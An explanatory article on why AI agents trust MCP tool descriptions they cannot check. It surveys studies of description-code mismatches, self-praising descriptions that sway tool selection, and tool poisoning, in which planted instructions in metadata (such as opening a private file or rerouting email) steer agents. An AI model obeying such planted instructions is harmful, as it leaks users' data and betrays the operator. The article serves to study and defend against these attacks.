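# Why AI agents trust tool documentation they cannot check

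## What does an agent know about the tools it uses?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. Most of these actions are calls to tools, which are programs with a narrow job, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or fetching a weather forecast. The model usually has little information about what a tool does beyond the tool description, a short text that the tool's author writes in ordinary prose.

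Human programmers also depend on documentation, but a programmer who doubts a manual can read the source code, try the function on a throwaway input or ask a colleague, and usually has some idea who wrote the manual. An agent typically finds a tool mid-task, in a list with many others, and chooses one based on that list.

### One request, step by step

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. In tool calling, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and software outside the model runs the request. When writing the request, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, a single sequence of text that holds the operator's standing instructions, the tool metadata, the user's requests and the results of earlier calls. Tool metadata is everything the model receives about a tool before calling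 it: the tool's name, its description, a specification of its parameters and sometimes a few labels.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, defines the format in which tools and agents exchange this information. Its official architecture overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes three participants. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that supplies tools and their descriptions, and a client is the component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. A server can run on the user's own computer, like the file-system server in the overview, or remotely, like the one the software company Sentry runs on its own platform. An agent framework, such as LangChain, usually sits between the protocol and the model. It collects the metadata,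 places it in the model's input and executes the calls.

Before a user asks an office assistant to summarise a report in the company's document store, each client in the assistant requests a list of tools from its own server. The list gives a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, and the framework copies the entries unchanged into the context window. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) found in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that frameworks insert the description word for word, and that the protocol puts no limit on its length or content. Hosts with very many tools can fetch definitions when needed instead of loading them all at the start, but the model still reads the text written by the tool's author.

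By the time the user's request arrives, the model's input may already contain paragraphs by several people neither she nor the operator has heard of. The model processes the whole input, chooses a tool for reading documents and writes a call with the report's identifier as the argument. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which runs its code and returns the text of the report. The framework appends that text to the context window. The model can then write the summary or, if the text is only the first half of the report, make another call.

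### A tool definition, field by field

Here is an invented but harmless definition for the document reader, in the format of the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
{
  "name": "read_document",
  "title": "Document Reader",
  "description": "Return the text of a stored document. If you do not know the document's ID, use search_documents first. Returns at most 200 pages.",
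  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "document_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the document, e.g. doc_4821"
      }
    },
    "required": ["document_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The server's author wrote every field. The readers differ, and so does what anyone in the loop can verify.

| Field | Who reads it | What the agent's software can verify before the call |
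|---|---|---|
| `name` | Model and client | That the name is well formed and does not clash with another |
| `title` | User | Nothing |
| `description` | Model; the user too, if the client displays it | Nothing |
| `inputSchema` | Model and client | That the arguments have the right type; not what the code does with them |
| `annotations` | Client; the model too, if the framework passes them on | Nothing |

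The few checks that exist cover only format. Software can confirm that `document_id` is a string, but not that the tool returns the document with that identifier and does nothing else. A person with access to the server's source code could check both, but no such person is involved when the agent uses the tool. The model sees the result afterwards, which can expose some errors. For example, a report that breaks off at page 50 contradicts the 200-page limit. But the result would not show whether the server had kept a copy of the report.

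Annotations give software something more definite than prose, but the operator of a hostile server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The first revision of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2024), had no annotations and defined a tool by its name, description and input schema. The March 2025 revision added four yes-or-no hints, on whether a tool modifies anything, whether the modification is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, wondered what a client could do with a flag it had no grounds to trust. The maintainers' March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the compromise, in which every annotation is a hint and clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

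### Why the model cannot look behind the description

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as a pair (D, C). D is everything the model can read about the tool, including its name and schema, and C is the code that will run. While planning, the model has D but not C. It chooses a tool and its arguments on the assumption that D summarises C faithfully, and MCP has no built-in mechanism for testing that assumption.

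Nobody on the user's side can check the documentation for a remote server by reading the server's code, because the code runs on someone else's machine. A local server's program is on the user's computer, so a coding agent with access to the files could perhaps inspect it if asked. But the tool list contains no code, so an agent that only follows the tool-calling loop never sees any. A local program may also pass its work to remote services whose code the user can't read.

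Running a server locally does not contain it either. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the client starts a local server as a process that may have the same privileges as the client, and the standard local connection is not a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can access). If the server is malicious, its code is already running with those privileges.

What an agent knows about a tool can also go out of date. The protocol lets a server notify clients when its tool list changes, and clients normally then fetch the new list. But clients receive this notification only if they subscribe to it, the server decides when to send it, and delivery is best-effort, as the Model Context Protocol overview explains. The programmer Willison has pointed out that some clients show users a tool's description at the start but don't alert them when it changes. The code can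 also change while the description stays the same, so someone who read the source of `read_document` in spring and approved it may not know what the tool does now.

### Three ways a description can fail

A tool's description can be false, its author can word it so that agents choose the tool over its rivals, or it can contain instructions unrelated to using the tool. Discussions of tool security tend to treat these as one problem, but should distinguish them because a check that catches one can miss the others completely.

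A false description is the most ordinary of these failures. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool described as a simple query, whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to personalise recommendations, but a user who doesn't want a record of her travels gets no warning, and neither does the model. In another of their examples, the developer describes a tool as searching local and cloud files, but the code searches only the local ones, so an agent could tell its user that a file does not exist when it is in the cloud.

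Shi and colleagues call this mismatch description-code inconsistency. By their definition, it occurs when the functions in the description differ from those in the code, or when the code has effects that the description leaves out. The second condition does not cover warnings about effects that never happen. Intent is irrelevant, so the term covers descriptions made inaccurate by an update as well as deliberate deception. Shi and colleagues found inconsistencies in roughly a tenth of the tools they examined.

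Descriptions written to get a tool selected become a problem once several tools offer the same service. Providers list their tools in registries and gain traffic or money each time an agent chooses one. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" and found that such praise made models more likely to pick the tool. The phrase makes no claim that anyone could check, even by reading the source code, so it would be odd to call it false. Providers write such praise to influence the choice between tools, but it doesn't help the model choose well. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, had already shown that editing a description can multiply a tool's use without any change to the tool.

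Descriptions written to sell a tool can become false. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the listings for real tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, with the sole objective of getting the tools selected more often. The descriptions came to list more and more kinds of data, including some that the tools mostly failed to return. The buying agents saw only the descriptions.

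Tool documentation can also contain instructions that have nothing to do with the tool. These are a form of prompt injection, which is text from an unauthorised source that a model acts on as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. In the familiar version, the text is hidden in content that a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Tool poisoning puts the text in the tool's metadata instead. The name comes from the security company Invariant Labs, which described the attack in April 2025. In a typical case, the description of a clock tool would also contain an instruction to open a private file, or a rule that outgoing email should go to a different address.

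A clock tool may keep perfect time and still have a planted instruction in its description. Everything the description says about what the clock does may be accurate, so comparing it with the code could turn up nothing wrong. The agent doesn't even have to use the clock, because the framework has already placed the description in the context window with those of all the other tools, and an instruction there can affect what the agent does with any of them. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) based its whole test of tool poisoning on this point. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted instruction with a legitimate tool and did not use the poisoned one.

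### Why ignoring descriptions is no solution

An agent needs tool descriptions to do its job, including the parts that look like instructions, even if they are this unreliable. A schema can specify that a tool takes a string called `location`, but the description has to explain whether that string should be a city or a postcode, what the tool does with it, and when to prefer a different tool.

In one case from Wang's experiments, a user needs to process a 300-megabyte file, and one of two similar tools accepts at most 5 megabytes while the other accepts 2 gigabytes. The model can learn these limits only from the tools' listings. The Model Context Protocol specification also advises authors whose tools create temporary records, such as a shopping basket, to state in the description how long the record lasts, so that the model can take this into account when deciding whether to create one.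 A model that follows such guidance from a tool's author is working as it should.

Agents therefore need to trust a tool's documentation only about how the tool works. The developer of `read_document` is entitled to explain how it works, but not to decide where the user's email goes. People make this distinction easily. A tenant follows the instructions on the boiler but would ignore a line on the same label about whom to pay the rent to.

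But the grammar of a description doesn't mark the boundary. The invented definition above contains the sentence "If you do not know the document's ID, use search_documents first", which is a legitimate instruction about another tool. Poisoned descriptions often take the same form, presenting the extra step as something the tool requires and giving a reason for it. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent then treats the step as a normal part of the tool's operation. A filter that removed every imperative, or every mention of a second tool, would also remove legitimate advice.

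Models differ greatly in how well they can tell a tool's documentation from instructions planted in it. Many of the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 often followed planted instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli found in 2026 that some models almost never did, while others still complied in nearly half of the tests.

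## How often is tool documentation wrong?

Tool documentation can mislead an agent even when no one is attacking it, for example when a developer describes a feature that she planned but never built. In the most careful measurement so far, Shi and colleagues at Fudan University compared descriptions with code for thousands of public tools in June 2026. Their detector found a mismatch in about one tool in nine, and correcting for the detector's errors raises the estimate to about one in eight.

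### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues also state their definition of description-code inconsistency as a formula. With F for a tool's functions and E for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere, a description is inconsistent with the code when

```
F(described) ≠ F(actual)    or    E(actual) ⊈ E(described)
```

where ⊈ means "is not contained in". They divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them all with variants of a file-search tool. The first four rows below are mismatched functions and the last three are undeclared side effects.

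| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
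| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

An "inconsistent" tool does not always have a false description, and some of these cases call for judgement. "Process local files" is true of a tool that searches them, and Shi and colleagues count it as inconsistent only because it is too vague for an agent to know what the tool does. Deciding whether an index takes up too much of a computer's resources requires a threshold, which their definition doesn't give.

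### How the detector works

The detector, DCIChecker, searches a server's source code for the four usual ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts the name, schema and description that a model would receive. It then gathers the code that would run by following calls from the tool's main function to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists calls that could have outside effects, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of environment variables (where programs often keep passwords). Three levels seem to be enough, since fewer than 5% of the calls at the third level led to more of the project's own code.

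The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with this code twice. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model gives a verdict, its reasons, and a subtype if it finds a mismatch. If both answers have the same label, the detector accepts it. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and tells it to look at the code again, separate real violations from nitpicking, and decide.

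Asking twice matters because the wording of the question greatly changes the answer. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools they had also checked by hand. When they asked only whether the description and code agreed, the model caught 47% of the inconsistencies. When they asked only whether the two disagreed, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it reported were false. Even when it could see the code, the model tended to accept a description unless it was asked to look for faults. The full procedure caught 97% of the inconsistencies, and 96% of those it reported were real. It needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools.

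### What the detector found

Shi and colleagues ran the detector on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers that earlier researchers had collected from public marketplaces. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that MCP's Python toolkit can generate the description from a comment in the code, so a developer who writes no comment publishes a tool without a description, perhaps without realizing it.

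That left 17,030 usable pairs of description and code. The detector flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2% of the pairs and 9.9% of all the tools. Mismatched functions made up 75.2% of flagged cases and undeclared side effects the other 24.8%. The most common subtype was overclaiming, at 35.4% of flagged cases, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because many developers describe what they intend a tool to do.

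At least one tool was inconsistent in 775 servers, or 35%, but 60% of all cases came from the 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools. Servers with several cases tended to repeat the same subtype, perhaps because their developers reuse templates and have fixed documentation habits. An agent's exposure therefore depends a lot on which servers its operator connects, so an average over all tools may be a poor guide for any particular agent.

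### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To check the detector, two of the researchers independently reviewed 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed as consistent, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They found that the detector had wrongly flagged 8 tools and wrongly passed 5. It had therefore caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, which is the source of the 97% figure.

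But that percentage holds only for a sample in which half the tools are flagged. In the full set, the detector passed about eight tools for every one it flagged, so a small error rate among the passed tools means many missed cases. Shi and colleagues do not reweight their results for this, but their figures are enough to do it:

| Detector's verdict | Tools | Inconsistent in the hand check | Estimated inconsistent tools |
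|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 1,907 | 192 of 200 | 1,831 |
| Consistent | 15,123 | 5 of 200 | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

On this estimate, 2,209 of the 17,030 tools are inconsistent, or about 13%. The detector caught 1,831 of them, so its recall (the share of real cases it finds) is about 83%. Both percentages are rough because the estimate of missed cases rests on just five tools. Allowing for sampling error in the hand checks, the true prevalence could be from about 11% to 16%.

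The reweighting leaves several limitations. The sample covers only Python servers, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers, and the method needs source code, so it cannot check remote servers whose code is private. The detector reads code without running it, so it can miss behaviour that depends on settings at the time of a call. The judge is a language model, and although the human reviewers corrected some of its errors, they had to make the same difficult judgments about vague descriptions and excessive resource use.

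### What happens when an agent relies on a wrong description

The mildest consequence of wrong documentation is a failed task. Shi and colleagues found a tool that its developer had described as a source of local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. An agent that chose it for a weather question would get exchange rates, and could at least notice the error.

Other cases would be harder to notice. According to its description, one tool that submits orders to a financial exchange requires the user to approve each order first, but its code submits the order directly. An agent might reasonably call this tool on a tentative request, expecting that the user could still refuse. A database tool is described as offering safe queries, but its code runs any command it receives without validation and saves the changes.

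Some tools do more than their stated job. A tool for saving generated code also changed the file's permissions, and a document reader left extra files on the disk after every call. The most worrying cases involve private data. A simple echo tool, which should only repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Another tool, for converting a "local PDF file", uploaded the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues classify this as both data leakage and overclaiming because they read the description as promising local conversion, though it could mean only that the file is local. Either way, the user gets no warning that her document will leave the computer.

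Shi and colleagues found these cases by reading code, without running the tools against live systems, so they cannot tell how often such mismatches cause harm in practice. They do not accuse the developers of malice, but an attacker could deliberately publish the same kind of tool. The agent could not tell whether the developer forgot the approval step or never meant to include it.

### A count of servers

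*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) compared the documentation of 10,240 servers with their code. Its program, MCPDiff, uses a language model to summarise what a server's code does and what its documentation covers, then computes how similar the two summaries are. It graded 1,393 servers (13.6%) as partial or rare matches, meaning that the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code does.

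The studies measured different things, so their apparent agreement doesn't confirm the corrected 13% for tools. Li and colleagues counted servers rather than tools, and compared the code with files such as the README, which people read when they install a server. An agent normally receives the tool descriptions. Li and colleagues also ignored overclaiming, the most common subtype in the Fudan study, because they were looking for concealed functions. They don't report checking their grades by hand. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published method, and their version detected 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-checked sample.

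Li and colleagues found that the documentation for longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage, left out the functions that submit and cancel orders. If the server offers these functions as tools, the agent will see them in its tool list, so the omission mainly misleads the person who installed the server. The researchers also found that a framework for building MCP servers has an undocumented function that can shut down any process on the computer. That may be a serious risk, but a function in a project's code is not necessarily a tool that an agent can call.

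Their most useful result is that popularity, which a cautious user might take as a sign of reliability, came with fewer severe mismatches but also fewer full matches. Severe mismatches fell from 3.5% of projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where most of this code is published, to none of the 19 projects with ten thousand or more. Full matches fell from 53% of the least popular projects to 29% of those with between one thousand and ten thousand stars, perhaps because large projects have more functions than anyone lists in a README.

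### Documentation that is poor but not false

An accurate description can still be unclear or incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked for these problems as well as inaccuracies in 10,831 servers collected in March 2025. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare descriptions with code and sort the problems it found into categories. The researchers then grouped the resulting 18 categories under four qualities of a good description: accuracy, functionality (whether it makes clear what the tool is for and when to use it), completeness and conciseness.

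They also tested whether these qualities affect which tool an agent chooses. For each of ten types of server, they kept the code the same, generated descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, and replaced the tools' names with random identifiers. GPT-4o-mini then chose tools for 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file" to detailed instructions with a full file path.

| Quality | Commonest flaws, with counts | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
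|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing description (3,572) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093) or of parameters (1,285) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The 3,449 servers with wrong parameter meanings would be 32% of the total, a high share for an error that can make an agent pass the wrong value to a tool. But the counts may be unreliable, because Wang and colleagues describe them sometimes as servers, sometimes as tools and sometimes as instances, and they report no check of GPT-4o-mini's labels against human judgement. Repeated names are also hardly an error in themselves. Many developers call a tool `read_file`, and this causes trouble only when an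 agent connects to two servers that both use the name.

The studies also differ on which errors are more common. Wang and colleagues counted more cases of missing side effects (773) than of described behaviour that did not exist (572), but the Fudan study found overclaiming more common than undeclared side effects. The two studies used different judges and categories, so the ranking is still uncertain.

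Wang and colleagues also took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote one description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o-mini chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They do not report how often the model chose those servers before the rewrite, so the exact gain is unclear.

The model couldn't see the code, so it could respond only to how the descriptions read, not to whether they were accurate. A false description with equally precise parameters might have done just as well, and persuasive wording can also win selections.

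*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of tool descriptions and whether better ones help agents finish their tasks. Programmers use "smell" to mean a sign of weakness that may not be an outright error. Three language models scored the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers on six components of a good description, and 97.1% scored poorly on at least one. The standard is demanding because it requires several sentences, stated limitations and examples. PayPal's "Creates PayPal Invoice Link" scores badly, though nothing in it is false. Still, 56% of the descriptions did not make the tool's purpose clear. Descriptions from servers maintained by companies such as PayPal and GitHub did not score significantly better than those from independent developers.

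In one of their examples, the description of a stock-price tool called for either a period or a start and end, but didn't explain how to supply the dates. A model asked about last March would tend to request a long period and download years of unneeded prices.

Hasan and colleagues had a language model rewrite such descriptions in full, and compared agents' results on 231 tasks in six areas, using four models. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, while the number of steps per task rose by a median of 67%. For three of the models, however, they took the results for the original descriptions from an earlier publication. The only model they tested with both versions was a small version of Qwen3. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, and it needed fewer steps on average. Agents did worse with the rewritten descriptions in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task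 area, and leaving out the examples made no significant difference.

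## In what sense is this Goodhart's law?

Because agents choose between tools by their descriptions, a tool's author can win more users by improving the description without changing the tool. This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people gain by raising it. The comparison works well for the choice between tools, but poorly for instructions planted in a description.

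### The original law

The economist Charles Goodhart coined the law in his paper *Problems of monetary management* (1975), at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The regularities Goodhart had in mind concerned money. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many set a target for some measure of the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart tells this history in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central banking blog. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited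 observation and no deeper analysis. His later explanation is that people change their behaviour when someone uses a measure to control them, and that authorities who have announced a target also want to appear to have met it.

The better-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was discussing examination performance, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in their glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. Once models choose tools by their descriptions, every tool author who wants users has a reason to write descriptions that make models more likely to choose their tool, even if nobody announces a target.

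### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a measure can break its connection with the goal. In the paper's terms, whoever uses the measure to choose is the "regulator", which here is the agent, acting for its operator. The goal is a tool that does the job well, and the measure is how good the tool's description looks to the model.

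A regressional failure can happen without anyone behaving badly. Every imperfect measure contains some error, and the highest score tends to be one that error has inflated. The tool with the best description will usually be good, but not as good as it looks, because part of its lead may come from a developer who happens to write well. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes this as the most benign of the four failures and the hardest to avoid. If it is the only problem, the agent should still choose the option with the highest score.

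Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its readings no longer have the same relation to wind damage. In ordinary documentation, detail and confidence may well accompany careful work. But a model that picks the most impressive of a thousand descriptions may choose one that is more detailed and confident than any careful developer would write. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

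Causal failures come from interfering with the measure or with whatever connects it to the goal. Suppose careful developers tend to write both good code and good descriptions. A good description is then a useful sign of good code, but rewriting the description does not improve the code. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

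An agent that only picks from a list changes no descriptions, so it cannot cause this failure by itself. A tool registry could cause it by having a language model polish every listing, because agents could then no longer use polish to judge which developers are careful.

Adversarial failure involves another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, perhaps a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A registry that pays authors per call creates a similar incentive. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, with G for a goal and M for the regulator's measure, the payment changes the author's goal as follows:

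```
G(author, after) = G(author, before) + M(regulator)
```

The author then looks for the easiest way to raise M. If one sentence of praise raises it as much as a month of work on the code, she will be tempted to write the sentence.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a related case mathematically. A statistical model learns from honest data, but people can alter the data they later give it, at a known cost. Models fitted by some standard methods then make biased predictions. A tool's author can alter the input at almost no cost.

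The four failures may not all belong under one law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind the original law. With tools, the distinction between honest error and manipulation matters a great deal, as a small calculation shows.

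### A worked example with ten tools

Suppose ten tools offer the same service. Each has a quality Q, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), so an average tool scores 0. Each description has an error E, drawn independently from the same distribution. The model sees only how good the description looks, D:

```
D = Q + E
```

An agent that could see quality directly would take the best of the ten. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one tool's quality is below x, and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x. The chance that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best tool's quality, whose average is

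```
∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54
```

The agent has to choose by D instead. D is the sum of two independent standard normals, Q and E, so its standard deviation is √2, and the highest of ten values averages √2 × 1.54, or about 2.18. Because Q and E have the same distribution, each contributes on average half of any given D, so the tool with the best description has an average quality of 2.18 / 2, or 1.09.

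Now suppose that the author of one tool, chosen at random, inflates its description enough that the agent always picks it. The tool's quality has nothing to do with why it was picked, so the average falls to 0, the same as if the agent had picked at random.

| How the agent's choice comes about | Average quality of the chosen tool |
|---|---|
| It sees true quality | 1.54 |
| It sees honest but imprecise descriptions | 1.09 |
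| Every author inflates by the same amount | 1.09 |
| Every author inflates by a different random amount (normal, variance 2) | 0.77 |
| One random author inflates and always wins | 0 |
| The author of the worst tool inflates and always wins | −1.54 |

Honest error accounts for 0.45 of the agent's loss, and a single successful manipulator accounts for the other 1.09. The last row may be closer to real incentives than the one above it, since someone with a poor tool has the most to gain from exaggerating. The inflated tool can do harm without winning every time. If a random tool won four requests in five regardless of its quality, and the agent chose honestly among the other nine for the rest, the average would be only about 0.21.

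*Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy for regressional failure. In this example, applying the rule means halving every score. That corrects the agent's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it would still choose the same tool. The correction is useful only when the agent must decide whether even the best-looking tool is worth using.

With honest descriptions, a longer list still helps, and the best-looking of a hundred tools would average 1.77 in quality. But this assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, then among the highest-scoring tools, a higher score goes with lower quality. Tool authors could easily produce such a tail by exaggerating,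 because hardly anything limits how far they can go.

### How much one sentence changes the choice

In 2025, Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured how much the wording of a tool's description alone can change which tool a model chooses. They took 258 single-tool requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, and added to each a second tool with the same function and parameters but an edited description. They presented each pair in both orders, for a total of 516 cases. A tool counted as used if the model called it with correct arguments and made no incorrect call to it. A model could use both tools in one case, so the shares of cases in which each tool was used can add up to more than 100%.

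They balanced the order because models tend to choose whichever tool comes first. When both descriptions were the same, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, used the first in 76.7% and never used the second correctly. In the ten-tool example, a tool's place in the list would also be a large source of error.

Some of this apparent order bias may come from the tools' names, which ended in 1 and 2. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that such a difference in numbering could drastically change how often a model chose each of two identical tools.

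The main results give the share of cases in which each model used the edited tool and the original, with the ratio between them in brackets.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, with a request for use whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% (7.5) | 66.9% / 8.5% (7.8) |
| The self-praise alone | 79.5% / 18.0% (4.4) | 58.1% / 18.2% (3.2) |
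| The request alone | 71.5% / 23.6% (3.0) | 49.8% / 25.4% (2.0) |
| A claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% (4.3) | 47.7% / 27.1% (1.8) |
| Google named as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% (1.4) | 37.4% / 37.6% (1.0) |
| A claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% (1.3) | 38.2% / 37.8% (1.0) |
| An example of use | 47.3% / 41.9% (1.1) | 46.7% / 29.3% (1.6) |
| Several edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% (12.2) | 69.6% / 6.2% (11.2) |

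Adding one sentence that praised the tool and asked for it to be called whenever possible took no effort, yet it made both models use the tool more than seven times as much. Combining that sentence with other edits raised the ratio above eleven.

The models differed on the milder claims. GPT-4.1 used a tool 4.3 times as often as its twin when the tool was described as "actively maintained", and 4.8 times as often when it was described only as "maintained". Qwen2.5-7B hardly responded to "maintained" alone, and famous names and user numbers had almost no effect on it. With those edits, it used each tool in close to 38% of cases, as it would have if it had chosen only by list position.

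Unlike the boasts, usage examples can help a model call a tool correctly, so preferring tools that have them may be sensible.

Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits against each other in 1,316 cases with ten models, three from OpenAI and seven small open ones. On average, the models used the tool with the self-praising sentence in 81.8% of cases and the unedited version in 7.3%. The effect was strongest in o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, which used the self-praising tool in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Adding only that OpenAI trusted the tool produced a split of 76.0% to 8.8%. Faghih and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning may amplify such biases.

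More praise did not always work better. The combined edit included the same sentence as the single-sentence edit, but outperformed it in only half of the models. With o4-mini, the combined edit beat the original description by just 45.4% to 37.8%. The sentence's position might matter, since it came first in the combined description and last in the simpler one, but the experiment did not test this.

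All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratios may not hold for 2026 models. Wang's 2026 experiments with praise had a similar result, which suggests that the effect is not limited to the Maryland test.

### Does the user lose anything?

The Maryland experiment shows that wording can sway a model's choice, but not that users end up worse off, because the two tools were identical. It is as if every tool in the ten-tool example had the same Q, so every choice was equally good. When the descriptions differed, the share of cases in which the model correctly called at least one of the tools stayed within about three percentage points of its level when the descriptions were identical.

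Perhaps models follow praise only to break ties. A person choosing between two kettles that seem identical may take the one with the nicer box, but would ignore the box if one kettle were too small. To show that praise harms users, an experiment would have to praise the worse of two tools and record how often the model picked it. It would also have to vary how clearly the descriptions showed the difference between the tools. A model might ignore praise for a tool whose description states that it can't handle the user's file, yet follow it when the description leaves out that limit.

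Tang and colleagues' experiment with real data-collection tools gives some reason to expect losses, because the listings came to advertise data that the tools mostly failed to return. A buyer who needed that data would have been better off with a listing that claimed less. Overclaiming is also the most common mismatch in real servers, though many of those developers may not have been trying to outcompete anyone.

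Sneh and colleagues point out that where providers charge by use, persuasive wording can move revenue from one provider to another even when their tools are equally good. If this continues, providers have less reason to spend money on the tools themselves. The quality of all the listed tools would then decline, which would eventually hurt users. An experiment with a fixed set of tools cannot detect that decline.

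### Rewriting descriptions in neutral words

If praise distorts the choice, removing the praise is an obvious remedy. Sneh and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft, tested this with real tools for ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation. For each task, a model chose among five tools, listed in random order, in each of 100 requests. The model would choose a tool with no advantage about 20% of the time. With the defense in place, the model first rewrote every description in an objective style and then chose from the rewritten list.

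They tested this against a fixed block of praise based on the Maryland edits, and against names and descriptions that a language model had tailored to get the tool selected. The table gives the share of selections that went to the promoted tool.

| Model | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, rewritten | Tailored listing | Tailored listing, rewritten | Listing tailored to survive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
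| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
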